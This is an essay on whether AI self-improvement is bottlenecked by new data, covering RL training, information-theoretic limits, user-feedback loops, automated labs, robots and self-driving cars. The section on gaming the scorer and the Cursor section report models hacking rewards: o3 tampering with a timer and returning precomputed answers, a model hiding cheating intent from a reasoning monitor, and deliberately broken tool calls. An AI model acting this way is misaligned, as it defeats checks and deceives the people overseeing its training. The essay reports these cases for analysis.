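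Short training on familiar problems mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, while long training on tasks of gradually rising difficulty can probably build new abilities out of old ones. A self-improvement loop would need new abilities to keep progressing, but it could also gain a lot from greater reliability. A model that solves a research problem in 95% of attempts instead of 2% needs about one attempt on average instead of 50, even if it has learned nothing new.

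### Gaming the scorer

Training rewards whatever the scorer accepts, which may not be what the designers wanted. In 2025 METR found that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 39 of 128 runs on research engineering tasks. In one task, the model was supposed to make a program faster. Instead, it found the correct answer that the grading software had already computed, returned that answer, and interfered with the timer.

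Monitoring helps only up to a point. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to read another's reasoning during training and flag plans to cheat on programming tasks. When they penalised the flagged reasoning, the model being trained learned to cheat without writing down its intention. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. Tom Reed uses this law in his broader argument for a data bottleneck.

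A scorer that works on a weak model's answers can fail on a stronger model's, because the stronger model finds flaws in the scorer that the weaker one never reached. Somebody then has to repair the scorer. Training can also be unstable when the scorer is exact. Chen and colleagues report a programming study in which success rates rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero, even though the check was genuine.

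### Fields without automatic checks

Skills learned from checkable tasks transfer to some other tasks. The model in *Absolute Zero* practised only on programs and improved more in mathematics than in programming. Training on mathematics questions raised the score of R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model from 26% to 31% on tests covering many academic subjects. In 2025 Maggie Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics carried over to other subjects better than training on worked solutions did.

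These results come mostly from tests with definite answers. In 2024, OpenAI asked people to compare its first reasoning model, o1-preview, with GPT-4o. They strongly preferred o1-preview for mathematics and programming, but not for personal writing. This evidence is old and covers only one model, but newer evidence is hard to collect because fields that lack an automatic check for training also lack an easy way to measure progress.

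Law is a useful test because the same evidence can support different conclusions for different clients. *Recursa* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads a collection of legal documents, writes practice tasks from them, and then works through supplied training tasks with feedback. It records what it learns as written instructions and notes, without changing the model's parameters. The share of new tasks it completed in full rose from 30% to 55% with one model and from 35% to 46% with another. No lawyer or stronger model guided the revisions, but the system depended on outside tasks and feedback. The stage that used them produced the larger gains, while the self-written practice mainly made the work more efficient.

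### Can AI build good environments unaided?

Models can already build some training tasks without help. In *Absolute Zero*, a small model wrote tasks that Python could check. In late 2025, Yuxiang Wei and colleagues at Meta extended the idea to real software by having a model hide bugs in existing programs and then learn to repair them, with no human description of the bugs. Its scores on two software-repair tests rose by about 10 and 8 points. However, people had written the programs, so the model had realistic places to put bugs.

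In these experiments, the harder job was to keep finding tasks worth learning from. Pu and colleagues saw useful new tasks almost run out, and Bailey and colleagues had to choose the targets and teach the Guide what to penalise. Models are also weak at writing down reusable know-how. On SkillsBench, a test Chen and colleagues describe, instructions written by people raised agents' success rates by 16.2 points, while instructions written by models made no measurable difference.

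Most of the self-play experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the leading companies' models. A stronger model might write better tasks and notice when its tasks had become useless. The companies have a strong reason to try this, since they now pay outside suppliers for RL environments, but they publish little about how well their own models create them.

Even a very capable AI system needs something to copy when it builds simulated environments for a model to practise in. It can check a simulated spreadsheet against the real program, and a bug it plants in software is a real bug. A model can also practise millions of times in a simulated hospital, but what it learns about patients will be only as accurate as the simulation's assumptions.

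## What can be learned without new observations

Two results from information theory extend the limit on a simulated hospital to any closed system, meaning one that takes in nothing from outside. The limit applies to facts that the existing data leave open. Both results are sound, but they ignore how much computing it takes to work things out from data, so they are a poor guide to what a real system can gain that way. They therefore don't prove that AI can't improve itself without fresh data, though people sometimes cite them as proof.

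### Two limits on closed systems

The data processing inequality concerns mutual information, $I(X;W)$, the average number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $W$. Suppose $W$ is a fact about the world, $X$ is the data somebody has collected about it, and $Y$ is anything a computer works out from $X$ alone. Then

$$I(Y;W) \le I(X;W)$$

If a drug has an even chance of working and a small trial gives the right verdict 90% of the time, the verdict carries about 0.53 bits of information about whether the drug works. A model can restate the verdict a thousand times or write a textbook about it, but the resulting text carries no more information about whether the drug works than the verdict did. A second, independent trial with the same accuracy raises the total to about 0.74 bits.

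The other limit concerns program length. The Kolmogorov complexity of $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$. For any procedure $f$ that a computer can carry out,

$$K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + c$$

This holds because a program for $x$ followed by a program for $f$ prints $f(x)$. The constant $c$ covers the few instructions that join them. In the 2008 essay *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a program that simulates the evolution of $10^{44}$ organisms, one estimate of how many have ever lived on Earth, and prints the winner. Even if the winner's biology is intricate, by this measure it is hardly more complex than the program.

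The argument against self-improvement is that an AI system without input is a program running on its own output, so it can gain neither information about the world nor complexity. To get smarter, it would need outside data. Zenil's theorem about models that imitate their own text relies partly on the same reasoning.

Yudkowsky discusses a more technical version, based on the problem of predicting whether a program will ever stop. No program can solve this problem for all programs up to a size much larger than its own complexity, which seems to imply that a system has to take in complexity to become more capable. He replies that the bound is only an upper limit. Random digits would raise a system's complexity as fast as anything could, but would teach it nothing. A system of low complexity can also be very capable. He guesses that the laws of physics would fit into about 500 bits, and a program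 that short, given enough time and memory, could produce a universe full of civilisations.

### The missing cost of computing

The rules of Go fit on a page, and they determine the result of perfect play from every position. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would have no uncertainty about the best move once it knew the rules. The data processing inequality would still hold, with both sides equal to zero. Real players can't search all of Go's roughly $10^{170}$ legal positions, so they can know the rules without knowing the best move. They improve by working out better moves, as AlphaZero did.

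The program-length bound also fits poorly with AlphaZero. The rules of the game and the learning method are both short, so by that measure the trained network contains little more information than they do, but it takes up megabytes and plays better than any person.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proposed a measure for learners with limited computing power. They consider only programs that can assign a probability to a dataset $X$ within a time limit $T$, and pick the one that gives the shortest total description:

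$$P^{*} = \arg\min_{P}\left\{\,|P| + E\!\left[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the number of bits still needed to specify the data given the program's predictions. For the best program, Finzi and colleagues call the first term epiplexity and the second time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure a limited learner can extract from the data, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that learner.

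A long string of alternating zeros and ones has little entropy or epiplexity, because a tiny program predicts it perfectly. A sequence of coin flips has high entropy but very little epiplexity. English text has high epiplexity, because predicting it well requires a large program that captures grammar, facts and some reasoning.

Calculation can increase both quantities. A cryptographic generator might stretch a 256-bit key into a million digits. The output contains only 256 bits of information by the classical measure, because anyone with the key can reproduce it. But Finzi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that the output of such a generator looks almost entirely random to an observer with limited computing power and no key. This calculation creates information, though nobody can learn anything useful from it.

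### Calculations that teach something

Finzi and colleagues trained language models on cellular automata to find out which calculations produce learnable structure. Each automaton is a row of 64 cells that are either on or off. At each step, a fixed rule updates every cell based on its own state and the states of its two neighbours. The models received a random starting row and had to predict the row 48 steps later.

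They compared three of the 256 possible rules. Rule 15 produces a repeating pattern. The models learned it quickly and then had nothing left to learn. Rule 30 produces apparent noise, and the models made no progress. Rule 54 produces shapes that move and collide in partly regular ways, and the models kept improving as they trained. The three programs are almost the same length and take the same amount of computation to run, but only rule 54 gave the models much to learn. A company that uses computing power to generate synthetic data could likewise produce data that is trivial or just noise.

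Epiplexity is hard to measure exactly. The simplest estimate adds up the gap between the model's current error and its final error throughout training, so a long, steady fall in error counts as a lot of structure. A stricter method usually gives values several times lower but ranks datasets in much the same way.

A second experiment suggests that a learner can acquire skills that the process that generated its data never used. Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid some of the starting cells from the model. Generating the data only required running the rule forwards. To predict it, the model had to work out what the hidden cells could have been, and the computing power it needed grew exponentially with their number. Finzi and colleagues compare this to a murder mystery, an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. The author can pick the murderer first and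 then write the clues, while a reader has to work out who it is from the clues.

The order of the data also matters. Finzi and colleagues trained some models on online chess games with the moves before the final position, and others with the position first. By classical measures, the two orders contain the same information. Starting with the position made the games harder to predict, but those models extracted more structure from them. They later solved chess puzzles about as well as the moves-first models and were clearly better at judging who was ahead.

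These experiments are small. Epiplexity also measures only how much structure a model absorbs, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the structure is useful for a particular task or true of the world. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a simulator that can teach a risk model how crises unfold. The risk model learns because it has to discover the pattern from the simulated prices. If it already has the simulator's code, the measured structure can drop sharply. In either case, the model learns about the simulator's market, which may not behave like the real one.

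The same caution applies to *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026), which trains one model to write data for another. The first model gets a reward when training the second on its latest batch lowers the second's error on the data written so far. Trivial text and noise get no reward, so this could help with the shortage of useful tasks that stalled several self-play systems. However, text that is consistent but false could get as much reward as an accurate description.

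*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes the information a system's internal state carries about its actual environment from the structure a limited learner can extract from data. Computing can in principle add to that structure without limit, but under the data processing inequality it cannot raise the information about the environment above what the system's observations contained.

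Under ordinary training, a model can extract only a limited amount of structure from a fixed dataset, however much compute it uses. Finzi and colleagues use formulas relating a model's error to its size and its data to estimate that, with unlimited compute, the extractable structure grows in proportion to $D^{1-\beta}$, where $D$ is the number of tokens and $\beta$ describes how quickly more data reduces the error. If $\beta$ is 0.3, ten times as much data yields about five times as much extractable structure. A learning method that scales differently might extract more from the same data.

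### Derivable, latent and undetermined facts

Whether an AI system needs a new observation depends on what it is trying to find out.

| Kind of knowledge | Examples | What it takes to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Derivable from known rules | The best move in Go; a proof; how well a new training method predicts existing text | Computing power |
| Latent in data already collected | The shapes of many proteins; a link between two medical literatures; the cause of an oddity in Mercury's orbit | Better analysis, often followed by a check |
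| Settled only by a new observation | A new drug's effect in people; what a buyer will prefer; the strength of gravity before anyone had measured it | A trial, a sale or a measurement |

Known laws often imply results that nobody can see just by looking at the equations. Physicists simulate particle collisions to work out such results, and *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) describes such a simulation as turning implicit structure into a form that a limited learner can use.

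Much of AI research can also be worked out from existing information. The code, the data and the random starting values determine the result of a training run, so the run is a calculation, although researchers call it an experiment. An automated researcher with enough chips could compare thousands of learning algorithms on existing text and tests without any new facts about the outside world. It couldn't learn this way whether people would find the resulting models helpful.

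The history of science has several examples of latent knowledge. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, while others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, have unusually thick blood. Hardly anyone had read both sets of papers. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment based on reading alone. Testing the idea still required patients, and a small trial a few years later supported it.

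General relativity followed a similar course. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows, and Einstein explained the shift in 1915 using existing data. His theory also predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, about a two-thousandth of a degree, which astronomers checked during the eclipse of 1919. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) proposes giving an AI system only the data that existed before a major insight and seeing whether it reaches the insight itself. Success would be good evidence that today's records hold more discoveries that people have missed. The test is difficult to run because the training data must contain no later trace of the answer.

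The closed-system argument holds for facts that the data do not determine. If two possible worlds would have produced the same records, no calculation from those records can show which one is real. The gravitational constant, $G$, is an example. Newton's theory predicts planetary orbits from the product of $G$ and the Sun's mass. Doubling $G$ and halving the mass of the Sun and every planet would leave all the orbits unchanged, so a century of astronomical observations could not determine $G$. Henry Cavendish determined it in 1798 by measuring the pull between lead balls.

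Improvements in computing change which questions need new observations. Quantum mechanics determines the properties of a molecule, but the computation needed for an exact answer grows so fast with the number of electrons that a laboratory measurement is often more practical. Better approximations would let researchers calculate some of these properties instead of measuring them. A patient's response to a drug, however, depends partly on details of the patient's body that nobody has recorded, and faster computers can't supply those details.

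### How far a better reasoner could get

In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky argues that people greatly underestimate how much existing data can reveal. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim in a pattern that carries one bit per second. The message stops after about a month and a half, when it has delivered some four million bits. It is a picture, and physicists spend years inferring what kind of space it shows. More pictures arrive, a decade apart. Eventually humanity understands the senders' physics and psychology well enough to outwit them.

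Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein learned far less from observation than is theoretically possible. Each new bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, so 500 perfectly informative bits could single out one 500-bit theory. A single colour frame from a 640-by-480 webcam contains more than seven million bits. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

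A computational physicist who blogs as titotal wrote the best-known reply in 2023. titotal argues that counting bits is misleading because most of them have no bearing on the question. A camera with its lens cap on still records plenty of pixels, but they contain no information about its surroundings. In a video of a falling apple, each frame after the first few mostly repeats what the earlier ones showed.

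Noise is one obstacle. By Newton's law, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 3 trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on each apple billions of times harder. Without air, each apple would move about a billionth of a metre towards the other in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about a tenth of this because of an arithmetic slip, which doesn't affect the argument.) If the gusts were random, averaging them out would take something like $10^{20}$ recordings. But titotal points out that two neighbouring apples might change the airflow in a way that always pulls them slightly together, and no number of recordings would remove that error.

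The other main obstacle is that too many theories fit the same observations. The apples might fall because the camera is in an accelerating spaceship, or because the ground pulls on everything equally. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, a reasoner has to assume an unseen object about $10^{25}$ times heavier than anything in the picture. The reasoner might also be looking at a computer simulation. titotal's pictures of an apple and some grass were generated by computer programs that contain neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

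Yudkowsky's defenders can answer that the equations of general relativity are short, so any reasoner that searched through simple theories would soon come across them. This supports his literal claim, which was only that the theory would be under consideration. But a system that is considering relativity along with thousands of rival theories can't use it to build a satellite navigation system, because that depends on knowing which theory is right.

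Chaos imposes a separate limit. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If errors doubled every day, measurements a thousand times as precise would extend a forecast by only ten days, and a more intelligent forecaster using the old measurements would soon be limited by their precision. Finzi and colleagues note that a learner can still discover the statistics of such a system, such as how often a certain state occurs, even when it can't predict the exact state. A superintelligence might therefore learn a place's climate very well from old records but be unable to predict whether it will rain there on a given day next year.

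Yudkowsky and titotal disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky accepts that a bit provides no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with, and titotal's argument about the apples requires only that. titotal accepts that an AI with the same experimental results could discover the known laws of physics far faster than people did. The characters in Yudkowsky's story also need new data. After years of analysis, a planet of exceptional scientists still had two rival theories of the first picture. The second picture decided between them, and the third forced a major revision of the winning theory.

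Yudkowsky's theoretical limit, like the argument against self-improvement, is weak because it assumes unlimited computing power, which a reasoner would need to test every computable theory. With that much computing power, a closed system would already have worked out everything that follows from what it knows, and a reasoner might learn a great deal from a few frames of video. Real systems still have much to work out from what they already know, and they will learn less from each observation than the limit allows.

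### Exploration and feedback

A more practical argument for a data bottleneck is that imitation might bring an AI system up to human level, since people can teach it what they know, but to surpass people it has to learn things that nobody knows. That requires exploration, meaning trying strategies that are not in the human record, and feedback from reality on whether they worked. Supporters point to AlphaZero, which had both, and to AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

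AlphaFold better supports the opposite view, that AI can discover new things from existing data. It learned mainly from well over a hundred thousand protein structures that laboratories had measured over about fifty years, and it then predicted unmeasured structures without doing any experiments. It needed ground truth, but most of that already existed. A system that had mastered every field might find many more such patterns, because no person has been able to read all of the evidence together. The argument that superhuman ability requires new observations is therefore too broad, though it holds for questions that existing records can't answer.

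Even rare feedback can be essential. Gwern's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes two-level systems in which a slow but accurate signal, such as bankruptcy or death, corrects a fast learner that may be misguided. A company can plan for months using its own forecasts, but if nobody buys the product, the forecasts were wrong. An AI system could similarly do most of its learning internally and use occasional experiments to correct its mistakes.

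Better reasoning would reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose one of a thousand compounds works. Testing them one at a time in random order takes about 500 trials on average. A chemist who could narrow the list to twenty would need at most twenty trials. If a single test could cover any group of compounds, ten tests would be enough to search all thousand. The skill of choosing experiments may depend on experience, since experts who do it well in one field usually need practice before they do it well in another.

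Neither theorem requires the missing observations to come from people. A telescope, a DNA sequencer or a log of failures in a computing cluster is also an outside source. People are still needed when the facts are about them, but often as subjects rather than teachers. Buyers reveal preferences through their purchases. A fully automated drug trial would still need patients, but their blood tests could show whether the drug works without anyone writing a demonstration or grading an answer. Some facts can still be learned only by asking, such as whether a person would approve of a plan after thinking it over.

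## Observations that machines and users supply

AI systems can get outside information from customers' reactions to their work, from laboratory machines and robots that measure the effects of their actions, and from decades of records held by organisations. These sources differ greatly in how fast they can grow and how soon they return a result.

### The proposal to learn from experience

David Silver, who worked on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. They think the human data that can still improve a strong system is nearly used up in mathematics, coding and science, and that human data can't contain discoveries nobody has made. They think an agent's own experience would get richer as the agent improved.

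They object in particular to rewards based on an expert's opinion of a plan before anyone has tried it, because a system trained this way can't discover a strategy that the expert underrates. They would rather reward a plan's consequences. For example, the people who eat a cake would score its recipe. A user would still choose the goal, such as getting fitter, and a second network would turn it into measurements such as heart rate and hours of sleep. Occasional feedback on the user's satisfaction would correct that network, so a little human data could guide a lot of learning.

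Their main recent example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated 100 million more. But AlphaProof got its feedback from a proof checker, which needs only computing power. Feedback in their other examples would come far more slowly. A language student's exam marks arrive after months. They also suggest using the level of carbon dioxide in the air as a reward for a climate agent, but that level would take years to show the effect of the agent's actions.

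*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) built on the proposal for cases where no reward exists. A website, for instance, rarely shows whether a visitor filled in a form correctly. The researchers had a model try other actions at each step of expert demonstrations, then trained it to predict what each action led to. In a second version, the model compared the outcomes and explained why the expert's choice was better.

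Both versions beat plain imitation on all eight benchmarks. On a simulated shopping site, a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 41.8% to 60.2%, and an 8-billion-parameter model using an eighth of the demonstrations beat imitation of the full set. Experience can therefore greatly reduce the amount of expert data needed. It did not replace the demonstrations, though, because reinforcement learning without them was unstable and gave the worst results. On a harder test with realistic websites, the best of the three main models succeeded only 8.5% of the time.

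Investors are backing more ambitious versions. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*, Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans agents that learn by trial and error instead of mainly from internet text. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, put its value at $5 billion in September. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes Oak Lab, which Sutton co-founded. Its founders argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep learning after its release. Investors' support is not evidence that the idea works.

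### What customers' reactions can teach

A deployed model gets feedback all day. A programmer keeps its code or deletes it, and a dissatisfied user complains or rephrases the request. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) turns such follow-up messages into a training signal for each token. If $x$ is the request, $y_i$ the $i$-th token of the answer and $o$ the user's next message, the signal is

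$$\log p(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i}) - \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

which measures how much more probable the model finds the token once it has seen the user's reaction. Suppose a user asks for a yes or a no, gets a full sentence and complains. The extra words then look less probable to the model, and training discourages them. Many reactions are less clear than this. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which uses follow-ups to rewrite bad answers, reports that filtering out poor-quality conversations is essential.

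In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the fastest such loop in commercial use with published figures. Their company, Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, and updates, tests and re-releases the model, all in about five hours. In a comparison run on live users, the model's edits survived in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages.

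Detecting such small gains takes a very large user base. If one session in ten normally ended in a complaint, a company would need roughly 150,000 sessions in each group to measure a 3% reduction reliably. Gains from frequent updates can add up, but Jackson and colleagues don't report how many updates produced these gains or whether later ones helped as much.

The model also learned to game the rewards. Cursor at first threw out examples in which the model had called a software tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed and fixed both problems. As agents take on longer tasks and users check in only every few hours, Cursor expects feedback to be less frequent but each piece to be more informative.

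A customer-service system at the Chinese delivery company Meituan showed larger gains. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a 31-billion-parameter model on its own failures with real customers. Over five rounds, the share of conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4, the model previously used. Customer satisfaction rose from 4.6 points below GPT-5.4's to 1.7 points above it. The satisfaction figures provide a separate check because they don't depend on the inspection process that also supplied the training examples.

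This loop still needs a lot of outside help. A stronger external model finds the failures and works out the repairs, staff fix faults in the surrounding software, and a person approves each release. A company that already has the strongest model would need another way to diagnose the model's mistakes. The model also has fewer failures to learn from as it improves, with about 64 per thousand conversations at the start and about 20 at the end.

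Learning from users can make a model worse if there is no reliable judge of which attempts succeeded. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small models work for simulated users by day and train every night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. Models that judged their own work improved and then declined. In a customer-service test where customers couldn't see whether the task was done, a separate model classified their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it approved were failures for which the customer had said thank you. Across 97 two-week runs, the more failures a model trained on, the worse it ended up, with a rank correlation of −0.81. The models were tiny and the users artificial, so the rate of decline may not carry over to commercial systems, but the problem of polite or uninformed customers surely does.

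AI companies can't train on everything their customers do. Since 2025, Anthropic has asked users of its consumer products whether it may train on their chats, but the policy excludes business customers. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default either. These restrictions apply to much of the work that would be most useful for teaching models skilled jobs.

Feedback grows with use, which has been growing very fast. Jackson and colleagues mention 10- to 100-fold increases in the amount of text that coding models process. But most of that text comes from the models themselves, and the new information is mainly in how people react to it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds few well-documented cases of reinforcement learning in live business systems, and nearly all of them improve one narrow component, such as the weights that match drivers to passengers.

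### Automated laboratories

Machines can run some experiments without a scientist at the bench. In 2023 the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory mixed and heated powders according to 355 recipes in 17 days. Its developers reported making 41 of 58 target compounds. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the results and concluded that the lab had made no new materials, partly because its software had misread the X-ray measurements. Running more experiments with the same software would have produced more of these errors.

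Experiments with liquids can run at much higher rates. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reactions for making a protein outside living cells. Robots carried them out over six rounds, and the cost of making the protein fell to 40% below the previous best. People still prepared the ingredients and loaded and monitored the machines. The result covers one protein and one production method, so it doesn't show how well the recipe would work for other proteins or methods.

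The average round contained about 6,000 reactions, but GPT-5 had only five chances to revise its designs using new results. Faster measurement can provide more such chances. In 2025 Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University described a system that keeps changing a chemical mixture as it flows through a tube and measures it every half second. In the earlier approach, each reaction had to finish before it was measured, which took up to an hour. The new system collected at least ten times as much data, though the gain in information was presumably smaller because neighbouring measurements are similar.

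A company can get more of this kind of data by buying more machines, as long as the machines can run the experiment. Pipetting liquids and photographing the results is fairly easy to automate. A chemist's full range of work is much harder to automate, because each new reaction may need different equipment and handling.

### Robots

Language models could start with text already on the web, but there is no comparable archive of what a hand feels when it picks up a cup, so robotics groups pay people to steer robots through tasks. For the DROID dataset, published in 2024, 50 people at 13 institutions took a year to collect 350 hours of demonstrations. In November 2025 the company Generalist AI said it had 270,000 hours of manipulation data and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate its collection would nearly triple in a year.

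Companies seldom publish what an hour of robot data costs, but a rough estimate is possible. The research robot Mobile ALOHA costs about $32,000 to build. If it lasts 3,000 hours and its operator earns $25 an hour, an hour of data costs about $36 before repairs and supervision. Even at $100 an hour, collecting 10,000 hours a week would cost $52 million a year, about 5% of the $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on RL environments. If money were the only limit, companies could therefore collect many times more robot data.

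In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) reviewed robots that learn from their own practice. They found many real gains, but none that clearly came from a robot getting better at improving itself. They also described several reasons why gains stop building on each other.

A robot that trains only on its successes soon collects examples of what it can already do. A robot that fails half the time produces a failure every two attempts on average, while one that succeeds 99% of the time produces one every 100. In one comparison Luo and colleagues cite, demonstrations that started from the robot's failures helped more than further autonomous practice. Those demonstrations require people again, at the point when practice has stopped working.

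Practice inside a learned simulation avoids wear on the robot and costs little, but the robot can learn to exploit the simulation's mistakes. In a system called PlayWorld, long training raised the reward in the simulation while success on the real robot fell.

After one part is fixed, another can also block progress. In a simulation study with 123 rounds of skill learning, the changes kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the target task because its vision system couldn't represent a relation that the task required. Hardware changes cause similar problems. A new gripper can make a learned grip useless, although the general strategy of letting go, backing off and trying again may still work.

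The equipment for learning has to pay for itself before such changes make it obsolete. Luo and colleagues express this as

$$\sum_i (s_i - m_i) > C_0$$

where $C_0$ is the cost of building a tool, $s_i$ is what it saves the $i$-th time a robot uses it, and $m_i$ is the cost of maintaining it. Suppose an automatic reset station takes 400 robot-hours to set up, then saves 60 hours on each new task and needs 10 hours of upkeep. It breaks even on the eighth task. If somebody replaces the robot after six tasks, the station has wasted 100 hours.

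Adding robots doesn't speed up learning proportionally either. In a system called ENPIRE, coding agents run experiments on real robots and rewrite the training software. Going from one agent and one robot to eight of each cut the time to learn a pushing task from about five hours to two. If Amdahl's law describes this case, nearly a third of the work could not run in parallel, and adding more robots could make learning at most about 3.2 times as fast as with one.

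A smarter model doesn't remove these limits, and for now it can add further delay. Luo and colleagues describe tests in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a humanoid robot. The model's deliberation took up about 90% of each run, and one attempt at handling an object took more than an hour. On other robots, overheating motors and emergency stops ended some of the trials. Faster chips or smaller models could shorten the deliberation but wouldn't keep the motors from overheating.

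### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have done this kind of learning on the largest scale. In 2009 Google started the project that became Waymo, which opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use such cars as an example of how safety slows learning in the real world. A developer needs cars on the road to discover how they fail, but it can't responsibly put many there until they rarely fail. As the cars become safer, the developer can run a somewhat larger fleet, which uncovers rarer problems.

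An accident can stop this data collection altogether. In October 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers, Cruise took its fleet off the road nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

Proving that a self-driving car is safe also takes a great deal of driving. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill fewer people per mile than American drivers do. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years. Strictly, the count would start again after any major change to the software. Companies therefore rely heavily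 on data from less serious crashes, which happen often enough to measure.

Simulation helped Waymo, which by 2021 had driven about 20 billion simulated miles, a thousand times its total on public roads. Engineers can replay a near miss in thousands of variations without endangering anyone, but they have more trouble simulating a problem they haven't thought of. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. By then the cars had covered well over 100 million miles without a driver.

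By late 2025 Tesla's customers had driven more than 6 billion miles with its driver-assistance software, many times Waymo's total. Yet Waymo succeeded first, and had been carrying the public without a driver for nearly five years when Tesla started its own robotaxi service with a company employee in each car. Waymo's cars also use laser sensors and detailed maps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data, but it suggests that a huge amount of ordinary driving data can't replace data on rare events and reliable sensors.

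Once Waymo's cars were safe enough, the distance they had covered without a driver grew roughly 4.5-fold a year, from about 7 million miles by October 2023 to 127 million by September 2025. In February 2026 the company reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. By its own analysis, its cars have about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers covering the same distance. The long delay came earlier, when the cars were still too unreliable to collect data without a person ready to take over.

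Software research carries less physical risk than driving. A failed training run wastes computing time but injures nobody, so an AI company can let its automated researchers make mistakes that a car company couldn't allow. Surgery, aviation and power grids are more like driving, and progress there may also depend on a series of cautious trials.

### Results that take time

Some experiments stay slow however many machines a company owns. If each round of an investigation takes time $\tau$, and $R$ rounds have to follow one another because each depends on the results of the last, the whole investigation takes at least

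$$R \times \tau$$

This serial delay limits the number of rounds in a year. Cursor's five-hour cycle allows about 1,750, while a plant breeder who needs to see how wheat does in the field gets one, or two by using fields in both hemispheres.

Running more experiments at once can reduce the number of rounds, but with quickly diminishing returns. Suppose a good design depends on 30 yes-or-no choices, which a researcher has to settle in order. About 1,000 simultaneous trials cover every combination of the next ten choices, so the work takes three rounds. Finishing in one round would require about a billion trials, and that round would still last as long as the plant, battery or patient takes to produce a result.

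Better reasoning can lower $R$ by ruling out bad options before anyone tests them. Researchers often try to lower $\tau$ by looking for an early sign of the final result. They may measure blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes, or heat a material to make it age faster. An AI system that understood the underlying process could probably find better early signs, but somebody has to confirm that they predict the result that matters. In the 1980s doctors prescribed certain drugs to heart patients because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats. A trial that reported in 1989 found that patients on two of them died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo.

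Serial delay matters less for AI research, much of which is computation, than for medicine, farming and materials that have to last for decades.

### Data that organisations already hold

AI systems can use existing records without waiting for new events. Factories, hospitals and laboratories have collected far more data than anyone has analysed. People who work with these records say that getting access to them is slow and that the obstacles are largely human.

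Much of the material is hard for a computer to use. Laboratory notebooks and inspection forms may exist only on paper or as scans of handwriting. Modern factory machines record their temperatures and movements, but the data often stays inside each machine, where even the team running the next machine can't see it. A manufacturer may therefore have no single record of how a product was made from start to finish.

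The labels also have to agree. One clinic may write that a patient left a trial by "investigator decision", while the standard code is "physician decision", and somebody has to confirm that the two mean the same thing. If the person who chose a label has left the clinic, its meaning may be impossible to recover. Records also tend to omit what seemed too obvious to write down.

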